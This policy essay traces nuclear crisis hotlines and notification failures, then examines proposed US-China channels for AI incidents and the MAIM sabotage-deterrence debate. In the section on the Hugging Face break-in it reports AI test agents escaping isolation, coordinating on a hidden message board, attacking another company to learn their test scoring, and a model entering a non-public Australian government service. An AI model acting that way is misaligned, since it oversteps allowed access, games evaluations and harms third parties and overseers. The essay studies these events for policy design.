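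An agreement of May 1988 requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice, through the centres, of every test of an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, launch area and landing area. The agreement's preamble, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), reaffirms the two sides' 1971 obligations.

This agreement would have covered the Soviet submarine missile test that caused the American alarm of March 1980. The 1971 rule probably did not cover it, because the missiles were not flying towards the United States. With notice, NORAD's officers would have expected the launches and known that Kamchatka was the target.

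### Brezhnev's complaint

The false alarm of 9 November 1979, when test data appeared on NORAD's live screens, was an obvious occasion for a notice. American newspapers reported it on 11 November. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, then brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from Brezhnev to Carter. Several histories date the visit to 14 November, but Vance (1979) told Carter about it in his evening report of 13 November, and a telegram to American allies gives the same date.

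Brezhnev began by writing that "reports have been received" of a false signal. The claim that upset him most, that nobody had told Carter or the defence secretary, also came from reports. He wrote that this meant the world could reach the brink "without the knowledge of the President". He insisted that such errors must be excluded completely, "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

The United States almost certainly had not used the hotline or any other agreed channel to tell Moscow about the alarm. Brezhnev did not mention a notice, and none appears in the American documents about how to answer him. If Washington had sent one, the officials who wanted a sharp reply would have had strong reason to cite it. A record of a notice could still be secret, as the ATOM codes were for decades.

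It is harder to decide whether the United States broke the 1971 agreement. The sensors had detected no unidentified objects and officers had quickly rejected the data, so American lawyers could have argued that there had never been a risk of war. However, Soviet intelligence might have noticed the American aircraft taking off. ATOM 666 nearly fit the case, because it was for a government that feared the other side might misread its actions. But the incident it described had to be nuclear.

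As Dobrynin left Vance's office, an assistant secretary of state gave him some reassurance, saying that the United States was still reviewing the incident but had several ways to keep its forces from deploying by mistake. The United States took three weeks to give a formal answer.

American officials spent much of that time arguing about Brezhnev's motives. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted to answer it sharply. His view had some support, because the Soviet news agency TASS had published the same argument on 15 November. NATO ministers were also due to decide in December whether to put new American missiles in Europe, and doubts about American control of nuclear weapons might have influenced them. Shulman, the State Department adviser, disliked replying at all. In a memo released by the National Security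 Archive, he asked whether Washington would not be concerned if it learned of a similar Soviet false alert.

Shulman was right that the question was reasonable whatever Brezhnev's motives, because a false alarm had occurred and American aircraft had taken off in response. Even so, the Pentagon and Brzezinski took charge of the reply, and Vance, apparently by accident, approved a version he reportedly disliked. On 4 December a State Department official gave it to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy who ranked below the ambassador. In it, the US government called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control", according to the National Security Archive. The Soviet government answered that it had acted from "profound and natural concern" and found the reply unsatisfactory.

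American allies heard the facts sooner. The Pentagon briefed the Dutch military attaché on 14 November because his defence ministry expected questions in parliament. Two weeks later, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told American diplomats at NATO to brief the allies on the alarm and stress that the safeguards had worked.

The press also reported the alarms of June 1980, and then the Soviet foreign minister and Dobrynin each asked American officials what had happened. The new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, told Dobrynin that false signals could not create a danger of war because people had to judge them. No known document shows either government sending an ATOM message during a false alarm. The Soviet Union is not known to have told Washington about its own alarms of 1978, 1979 and 1983.

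### The Norwegian rocket

Norway gave notice before the launch that alarmed Russia in January 1995. On 21 December 1994, its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three scientific rockets that could be launched on any morning between 15 January and 10 February. One was a four-stage Black Brant XII, and most of the letter listed the sea areas where its parts would fall. The ministry asked the embassies to inform their governments and added that no reply was necessary, so it had no way of knowing whether the information had reached any radar operators.

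The Black Brant took off early on 25 January. The report of its launch reached at least one command centre in Moscow, though it is not certain which. Forden and colleagues worked out why the rocket looked threatening. Its spent third stage trailed it at about the same distance as the discarded first stage of an American Trident missile, and it shed its nosecone at a similar height and speed. It was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the Russian radars just before a larger attack. Russian officers reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Their satellites were watching the American missile fields and had detected no launches.

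Podvig thinks the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received Norway's notice. The rocket was much bigger than anything launched from the site before. Norway had launched more than 600 rockets there, so a Russian official could easily have filed the notice as routine without noticing what "four-stage" implied. In that case a faster channel alone would not have helped. The notice would also have had to describe, for the radar crews, what the rocket would look like on their screens.

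Accounts of what the Russian leaders did vary widely. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert and spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases", the terminals through which Russian leaders could authorise a launch. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his terminal. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that aides only showed him the terminal the day after the incident. Podvig's doubts are well founded, so the incident is better evidence that notification failed than that war was close.

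Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that if Norway had sent the notice to Russia's risk reduction centre, it would have reached the right people. That is plausible, since the centre is in the defence ministry and Norway's letter had gone to the foreign ministry. But the Moscow office would still have had to get the notice to a radar crew on the Kola peninsula. Norway was not a party to the 1988 agreement, which in any case covers strategic missiles, not research rockets. Norway changed its notification procedure afterwards.

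In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed on a more ambitious remedy, the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have sat in the same building and shared what their countries' satellites and radars detected. A Russian officer puzzled by a rocket could have asked an American colleague about it at once. Officers from both countries had already worked together in Colorado around New Year 2000, in case the date change caused false alarms. But the Moscow centre never opened. Disputes over taxes and legal liability held it up at first, and relations then got worse.

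The Moscow centre would have been most useful for launches by other countries, such as Norway's. If Russian officers had suspected an American attack, they would have had little reason to trust American data showing that there was none.

### Calls to Beijing and a missile from India

The United States and China agreed on a presidential hotline in April 1998. A year later, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States called a mistake. Clinton tried to telephone the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not speak to him for a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The fighter pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing there. Senior Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for many hours.

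The equipment was not the problem in either case. Chinese officials may have been unwilling to speak until their leaders had agreed on a position, or may have meant their silence as a protest. The silence was certainly deliberate in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

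China does not object to hotlines in general. Miller lists Chinese lines to Russia, South Korea, India, Vietnam, Taiwan and Japan, and one to the United States for cyber incidents. China and Russia also notify each other of missile launches and exchange information about troops near their border. But Chinese diplomats argue that preventing crises should come before managing them. In a 2023 paper quoted by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, they objected to countries that provoke confrontation while calling for less nuclear risk. On this view, answering an American call during a crisis could make it easier for the United States to continue whatever caused it. China may raise the same objection to a channel for AI incidents.

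India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. The missile, widely identified as a BrahMos cruise missile, carried no warhead. It came down near the town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. Pakistan's armed forces announced the incident the next day. India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan complained that India should have told it immediately.

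The Indian and Pakistani armies had a hotline that their directors of military operations normally used every week, so India could have called within minutes, but no agreement clearly required it to. The two countries had promised to announce ballistic missile tests, but this was a cruise missile. Another agreement covered accidents with nuclear weapons, and this missile was not carrying one. In 1976, the ATOM codes had included almost exactly this accident, in which a missile without a nuclear warhead flies the wrong way.

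A notification rule might not have been enough to make India report the launch promptly. India's officers needed time to find out what they had fired and where it had gone, and they may have hoped that nobody would make the launch public. In August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers over it. Staff who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to delay a report, even to their own superiors.

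### Why some channels carry more traffic

The risk reduction centres have been used more steadily than any crisis line. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. Its staff test the line to Moscow every two hours by contacting a person at the other end. Even in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, the centre received 891 notices from Russia under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, and sent 1,182. Russia suspended the treaty the following February, but both governments continued to announce their missile launches.

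Frequent testing does not fully explain this, because operators in Washington and Moscow also worked together on the hotline every hour in the 1970s, and the Pentagon thought they had an excellent relationship. The main difference is who may send a message. Every real message on the hotline needed the president's approval, so using it was itself a political decision. Gottemoeller and Zhukov emphasise that the centres' notices have agreed formats and standing approval, so nobody "up the chain" has to decide whether to pick up a telephone. They suggest adding a special format for emergencies, which the system would flag as urgent.

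The volume of messages can give too favourable an impression, though. Governments send most of the notices because treaties require them to keep reporting where their forces are. Between 2017 and 2022 the American centre handled almost 12,900 New START notices but only 26 about cyber security, which the United States and Russia had added to its work in 2013. New START notices describe planned or completed movements that neither government minds reporting. An accident is harder to report because it is embarrassing and its cause may be unknown for days. The Indian case shows that a government may not report an accident even when it is in regular contact on other matters.

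Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov believe the centres have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, though they admit there is little public evidence of cause and effect. Their best example is 11 September 2001, when the United States raised its military alert after the terrorist attacks. The military's own link to Moscow was out of action because it ran through the Pentagon, which a hijacked plane had hit. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction centre to tell Russia about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia".

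Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone George W. Bush that day, and he offered help. The routine channel was clearly useful, because it was working and staffed when another link failed. It is less clear whether the message reassured Moscow. The attacks were on television around the world, so Russian officers could see an obvious reason for the alert, and relations were fairly good.

### Can a message reassure a suspicious government?

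Leaders have used hotlines to make threats as well as to reassure. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the American and Soviet leaders exchanged twenty messages. According to Miller, Lyndon Johnson tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States was restraining Israel. Kosygin replied that Johnson's account of the fighting in Syria was "not borne out", and warned that Soviet military action might lead to a clash. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. In 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger used the hotline to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Taylor and Bean (2022) found in *Close Calls* that the institutions behind nuclear hotlines have several competing ideas of what "communication" on them means.

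A sincere message is weak evidence if a dishonest government would have sent the same one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader thinks an attack is twice as likely as an accident before the other side sends the message "this was an accident". If 90 per cent of governments that had an accident would send it, and 80 per cent of those planning an attack would too, the chance of an attack falls only from 67 to 64 per cent. If only 5 per cent of attackers could send a convincing version, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The message therefore needs to contain something an attacker could not easily provide, such as the exact point where a stray missile will land, which the receiving country's radar can confirm.

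A reliable notification system makes most launches less alarming, but it makes a launch more alarming when notice fails to arrive. If Russia received accurate notice of every launch from Norway, an unannounced rocket would look more suspicious than if notices were often missing.

A more recent attempt at reassurance came in October 2020, when American intelligence indicated that Chinese commanders feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and later told the Senate that he had assured Li that none was coming. No crisis followed, but there is no public Chinese account of whether Li believed him. In 1982, the Soviet Union's promise not to use nuclear weapons first failed to convince American officials, partly because they thought the new Soviet missiles were meant for a first strike.

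Restraint can be more convincing than a promise when the other side can see it. When Putin announced a special alert for his nuclear forces at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, the United States left its own alert level unchanged and postponed an ICBM test. Russia could use its own satellites to check that the United States had not launched a missile.

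## What are AI crisis channels being built to handle?

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two countries that build the most capable AI models, agreed to set up an AI crisis channel. Such a channel is a standing line between governments for warning each other about AI incidents. An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Two months later, the two governments had still not said publicly which incidents their channel would cover.

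### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and National Security Council staff ran them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by mid-2026.

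The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society thinks this was mainly because the officials in charge could neither test advanced AI models nor control their release. That may be part of it, but new presidents often drop their predecessors' projects, and the talks might have ended even with a better-qualified delegation.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced an official dialogue on AI, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal and terrorist groups. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, reports his comment and says the two countries had no dedicated channel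 for AI incidents at that point.

On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China had long wanted to reopen that issue. China's commerce ministry counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Placing AI under the trade consultations gave it a negotiator with direct access to Trump, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt work on the channel.

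Trump sounded unenthusiastic. On 24 September, just before his summit with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The White House announced the channel the following night.

The two governments published almost the same text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. In each, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese version refers to AI, while the American version refers to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Officials seem to use the term in that broad sense, though a literal reading might exclude most incidents involving today's models.

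Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. They had also agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority as subjects for the talks.

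Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without trying to define it. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

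The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement also concerns how each country uses its own AI, and does not help an official decide when to warn the other country about an accident.

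### What the governments have left open

It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. In September, Bessent told CNBC that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate during an incident, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* from Hong Kong's now財經. By 17 November, the day before the summit opened in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date for the session. A week later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新網), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote that the session was due in November but did not say whether it had happened.

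Officials may have met quietly during the summit, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session. The two governments may also have had different deadlines in mind, since the White House had promised the next exchange "by" November and China had promised it "in" November. If there was a separate meeting, neither government has published any rules for the channel from it.

Basic rules are missing. In September, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* which incidents would be serious enough for a message or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes found the same gaps in mid-November. The governments had not said who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected prompt warnings, but no public text sets a time limit for sending or answering one.

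Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also discussed these gaps in an article that 华尔街见闻 republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the writer that time was very short in September, so the two countries planned to work on specific issues in November. The writer wanted them to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They could then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report.

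A penalty for silence would be the hardest of these to agree on. Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication rather than a treaty, and Elmgren and Koh want it to be voluntary because they think governments will accept it more readily. A voluntary channel could open sooner, but it would let governments stay silent about their most embarrassing accidents.

Staffing a crisis channel is difficult because the officials who understand advanced models usually can't make decisions about them. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the leading companies, but only by voluntary agreement. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Bessent has much more influence, but his staff is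 small and the Treasury has little experience with AI. In China, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army share responsibility, and none clearly has the job of judging the risks of advanced models. An urgent message could therefore reach an official who can't tell how serious it is, or an expert who can't act on it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and published its findings in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring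 the test.

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so no government had to explain the attack to another. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, its security staff would have seen hundreds of intruders working together and might have traced them to the United States, but they could not have seen that the agents were trying to find out their own test scores.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that a government may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and may retaliate for an accident. China and the United States already suspect each other's AI. A Chinese government database of software flaws listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

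A smaller incident did cross a border. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and testing. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, so the case is not a good guide to how China would react, but it shows that such an incident can have a foreign victim.

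### Which incidents would each design cover?

Researchers had proposed several designs for a channel, which differ mostly in scope, before the governments agreed on one. Elmgren and Koh want a narrow system for urgent notices, run by civilian agencies. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, calls for regular meetings where officials would write the notification rules and later review what happened.

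*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), the oldest of these proposals, is broader. It calls for a hotline covering both civilian and military systems, along with an agreement modelled on the 1971 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. Xiao would start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, an arrangement that could later develop into a fuller crisis channel.

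| Design | Incidents it includes | Incidents it leaves out | Would it cover the Hugging Face break-in if the victim were Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal, September 2026 | Those serious enough to be national security events | Less serious ones | Only if officials thought it serious enough |
| Elmgren and Koh | Malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders | Clearly hostile acts attributed to a state, and problems that develop slowly | Probably, if it needed an urgent, large-scale response |
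| Godek and Elmgren | Those that fit definitions the two governments would agree on | None fixed in advance | Only if the agreed definitions included it |
| Ruhl | Accidents and unexpected behaviour in civilian and military systems, including other countries' systems | None specified | Yes |
| Xiao | Major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures of critical infrastructure, and software vulnerabilities | None specified | Yes |

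The break-in fits every design that lists the kinds of events it covers, but it may not have been big enough to qualify. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as one that endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". An attack on one company's platform might not meet that standard, but the same agents inside an electricity grid clearly would. In the first hours, officials might not know which they were dealing with.

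Xiao's list has no such threshold. "Unexpected frontier model behavior" would cover the break-in from its first minute, but advanced models do unexpected things every day, most of them harmless. If officials took the phrase literally, they would bury important notices under trivial ones. Xiao does use the word "major" for safety incidents, so she presumably expects someone to set a threshold, but she does not suggest where.

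### When the victim suspects a state

Elmgren and Koh exclude clearly hostile acts attributed to a state from the channel because they want it to carry technical facts, not accusations. This is sensible, since neither government is likely to use it to report its own hacking. The exclusion would not prevent the United States from reporting a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI could tell the US government that its agents had escaped from a test, and the government could pass this on as an accident.

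The exclusion would work less well for the Chinese side. If Chinese officials had concluded that the United States was attacking, they would think the event should be handled elsewhere, perhaps through a military line or a plan for retaliation. They would be least likely to use the channel when they most needed an explanation. The word "clearly" keeps doubtful cases within the channel's scope, but a government that believes it is under attack may not feel much doubt. It would help if either side could ask about any event, even a suspected attack, without first calling it an accident.

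Ruhl's hotline avoids this problem by including military systems. In one of his examples, an American military drone malfunctions in the South China Sea, and American officers tell their Chinese counterparts that its behavior is unintentional. In another, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure, so it calls Washington. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to a Hugging Face break-in abroad.

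Ruhl also suggested that each country give notice of large training runs and new military AI. Notice of training runs would probably not have helped in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents escaped during a test. The proposal also depended on companies telling their own government first. Ruhl pointed to a 2023 American executive order that required them to, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

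Including the armed forces has drawbacks. Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue on regular talks between the American and Chinese militaries about encounters at sea and in the air. China cancelled a round of those talks and other military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The existing telephone line between the two defence ministries also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, so it would be useless in a fast-moving cyberattack unless the governments changed its rules.

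Elmgren and Koh therefore prefer civilian hosts. They suggest the US State Department, which already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with technical help from CAISI. The Chinese foreign ministry and internet regulator could do the same work in Beijing. Civilian hosts may be less exposed to military disputes, but they would not guarantee an answer. Chinese leaders and officials ignored calls from the American president in 1999 and the American ambassador in 2001, and Elmgren and Koh accept that politics can disrupt any channel between the two countries.

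### What would the first message say?

A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, and the company that built the AI system or the victim of the incident will often know first. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that neither country has a well-developed system for companies to report AI incidents to the government, but they think the two governments should not wait for one before opening a channel.

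Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said AI companies were responsible for their own actions. That may be fair, but it leaves open who would have called a foreign victim's government, and how soon. If OpenAI's lawyers had wanted to finish an internal investigation first, American officials might have had nothing to send that government until it was done.

Even an honest early message would have been incomplete. On the first day, American officials could perhaps have told China which company's agents were responsible and that nobody had ordered the attack, but not why the agents had done it. METR published its account of their motives the month after the attack. A suspicious government might find such an early message unconvincing. Godek and Elmgren's plan for a joint review after each incident would help the two sides go through the evidence once they had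 it, but it would not help much if China had already retaliated.

The victim might also need practical help. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that his staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards had blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue has an interest in telling this story because his business depends on open models, but it points to a need for technical help that the proposals mostly leave aside. A foreign company in the same position would want to speak to an engineer at OpenAI who knew how to stop the agents. Contacts between two government offices would help only if those offices could find that engineer quickly.

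### Alerts beyond Washington and Beijing

On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reported, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

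If OpenAI's agents had broken into a French company after that date, the Paris Call would probably have applied, because both OpenAI and the French government had signed. OpenAI could still have decided for itself whether the incident was serious and when to report it. The promise would have been of little use to a Chinese victim, because China had not signed and a message from OpenAI alone could not have assured Beijing that the American government was uninvolved.

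The break-in could also have gone the other way, with agents built on a Chinese model attacking an American company. China has made some preparations at home. Elmgren and Koh report that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and they take this as a sign that the government sees the danger. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning and respond to emergencies. An official who has to manage an AI accident at home is more likely to have facts to share, but a domestic plan does not oblige China to share them with other countries.

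China would have another difficulty, because many of its leading companies let anyone download their models. EconoTimes describes the planned channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving "its" models. If somebody in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and lost control of the agents built on it, Beijing might know no more about the attack than Washington did. The same would be true for Washington with an open American model. The governments would have to decide whether the duty to warn belongs to the country where a model was built, the country where it is running, or whichever country notices the problem first.

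## Which lessons of nuclear warning carry over to AI, and which do not?

Some designs for AI crisis channels, such as Ruhl's, copy nuclear agreements directly. The comparison is useful because officials in both fields may have to judge an alarming event before they understand it. But an AI incident produces a different kind of evidence, and it may be unclear whether anyone intended the event.

### Practices worth copying

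Keeping tests away from live systems is the nuclear lesson that carries over best to AI. NORAD got a separate test facility only after a simulated attack reached its live displays in November 1979. The Hugging Face break-in also began as a test, run by OpenAI, but it was a real attack on another company rather than a false report of one. AI tests also need stronger barriers than NORAD's, because an AI agent might look for a way out of the test system. NORAD's simpler precaution of telling everyone about a test beforehand could help too. If a company told its government before a risky hacking test, officials would know where to look when a victim called.

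Independent confirmation also carries over, though it is harder to arrange. NORAD's officers could check a false attack warning against satellites and radars. In an AI incident, investigators could compare the victim's network logs with the AI company's own records of what its agents did. If two agencies read the same logs and agree, they have confirmed very little, just as the five launches reported to Petrov all came from sunlight reaching one satellite. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a case with better confirmation. A network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence had planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the operation without using any records from the AI systems.

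Governments will also need records of the alarms that came to nothing, like NORAD's count of possible threats. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, has thousands of entries, but it can't show how many suspicious events security staff examined and dismissed. *Designing escalation criteria* tested its rules for alerting other countries on ten incidents. Under the rules, officials would have escalated a case of state-sponsored espionage and discarded one about military targeting because it was outside their scope. Ten chosen cases can show whether the rules give sensible answers, but not how many false alarms they would raise in a year.

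Several researchers want AI channels to be in regular use, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are. Elmgren and Koh would keep their proposed channel active with non-emergency exchanges. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings of technical experts, perhaps with a promise to make unscheduled contact when something urgent happens. MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 Geneva talks went badly because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

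Regular use of a crisis channel makes it more likely that someone competent will answer. It may not make a government report its own accidents, since the nuclear centres carried thousands of treaty notices but only a handful of messages about cyber security.

Governments may have more time to judge an AI warning than they had to judge a nuclear one in the Cold War. No warhead is on its way, and a victim can often gain time by disconnecting a network, which harms nobody abroad. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends measures like circuit breakers when people lose control of AI by accident. SAC's bombers had a similar advantage over missiles because they could turn back. But a government that believed its rival was about to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI might not think it could wait.

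### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) rather than let it succeed. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked.

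Under MAIM, each government would watch the other's data centres, chip purchases and researchers. If a government thought its rival was making a bid for dominance, it might begin by secretly degrading training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. If the rival carried on, the government could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Each side would expect this response and so have a reason not to make the bid. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves.

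A false alarm could trigger sabotage under MAIM more easily than it could have triggered a missile launch. Launch under attack required sensors to report missiles in flight. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes states disrupting AI projects "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats", so the trigger is a belief about what a project will become. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage what they believe is a surge towards superintelligence, but China is only getting ready to launch a national cloud computing service.

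The closest Cold War precedent is Operation RYAN, the KGB's search for signs of attack. An AI version would count chips, data centres and power supplies, all of which would also increase in a commercial boom. These counts could also miss a real advance. Arnold notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms and needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals.

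An ordinary fault could also look like sabotage. The results of training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought this would help saboteurs hide. A company would also struggle to tell a bug from an attack, and its government might retaliate for a bug.

### The critics and the replies

Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned that each side would watch the other's AI so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which discouraged a first strike because the victim could still retaliate. MAIM makes threatening a first strike the normal way to keep the peace.

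*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike as worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation. If I is 1 and D is 100 (invented numbers), the prize must be worth about 12 when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of preventing retaliation, and 910 when the chance is 10 per cent. Forces that can survive an attack keep that chance low, which makes waiting safe. For a race to build AI that matches people at every intellectual task, the paper assumes that the winner would dominate completely and the loser could not strike back, so waiting would bring no safety.

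Other critics doubt that sabotage would work. MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping advanced AI development at a much earlier stage, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers could go back to a saved copy of the model and continue. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. In war games where the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, both projects slowed down but continued. MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

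In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence, where everyone would know that an attack had occurred. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that some of them may not have heard of it.

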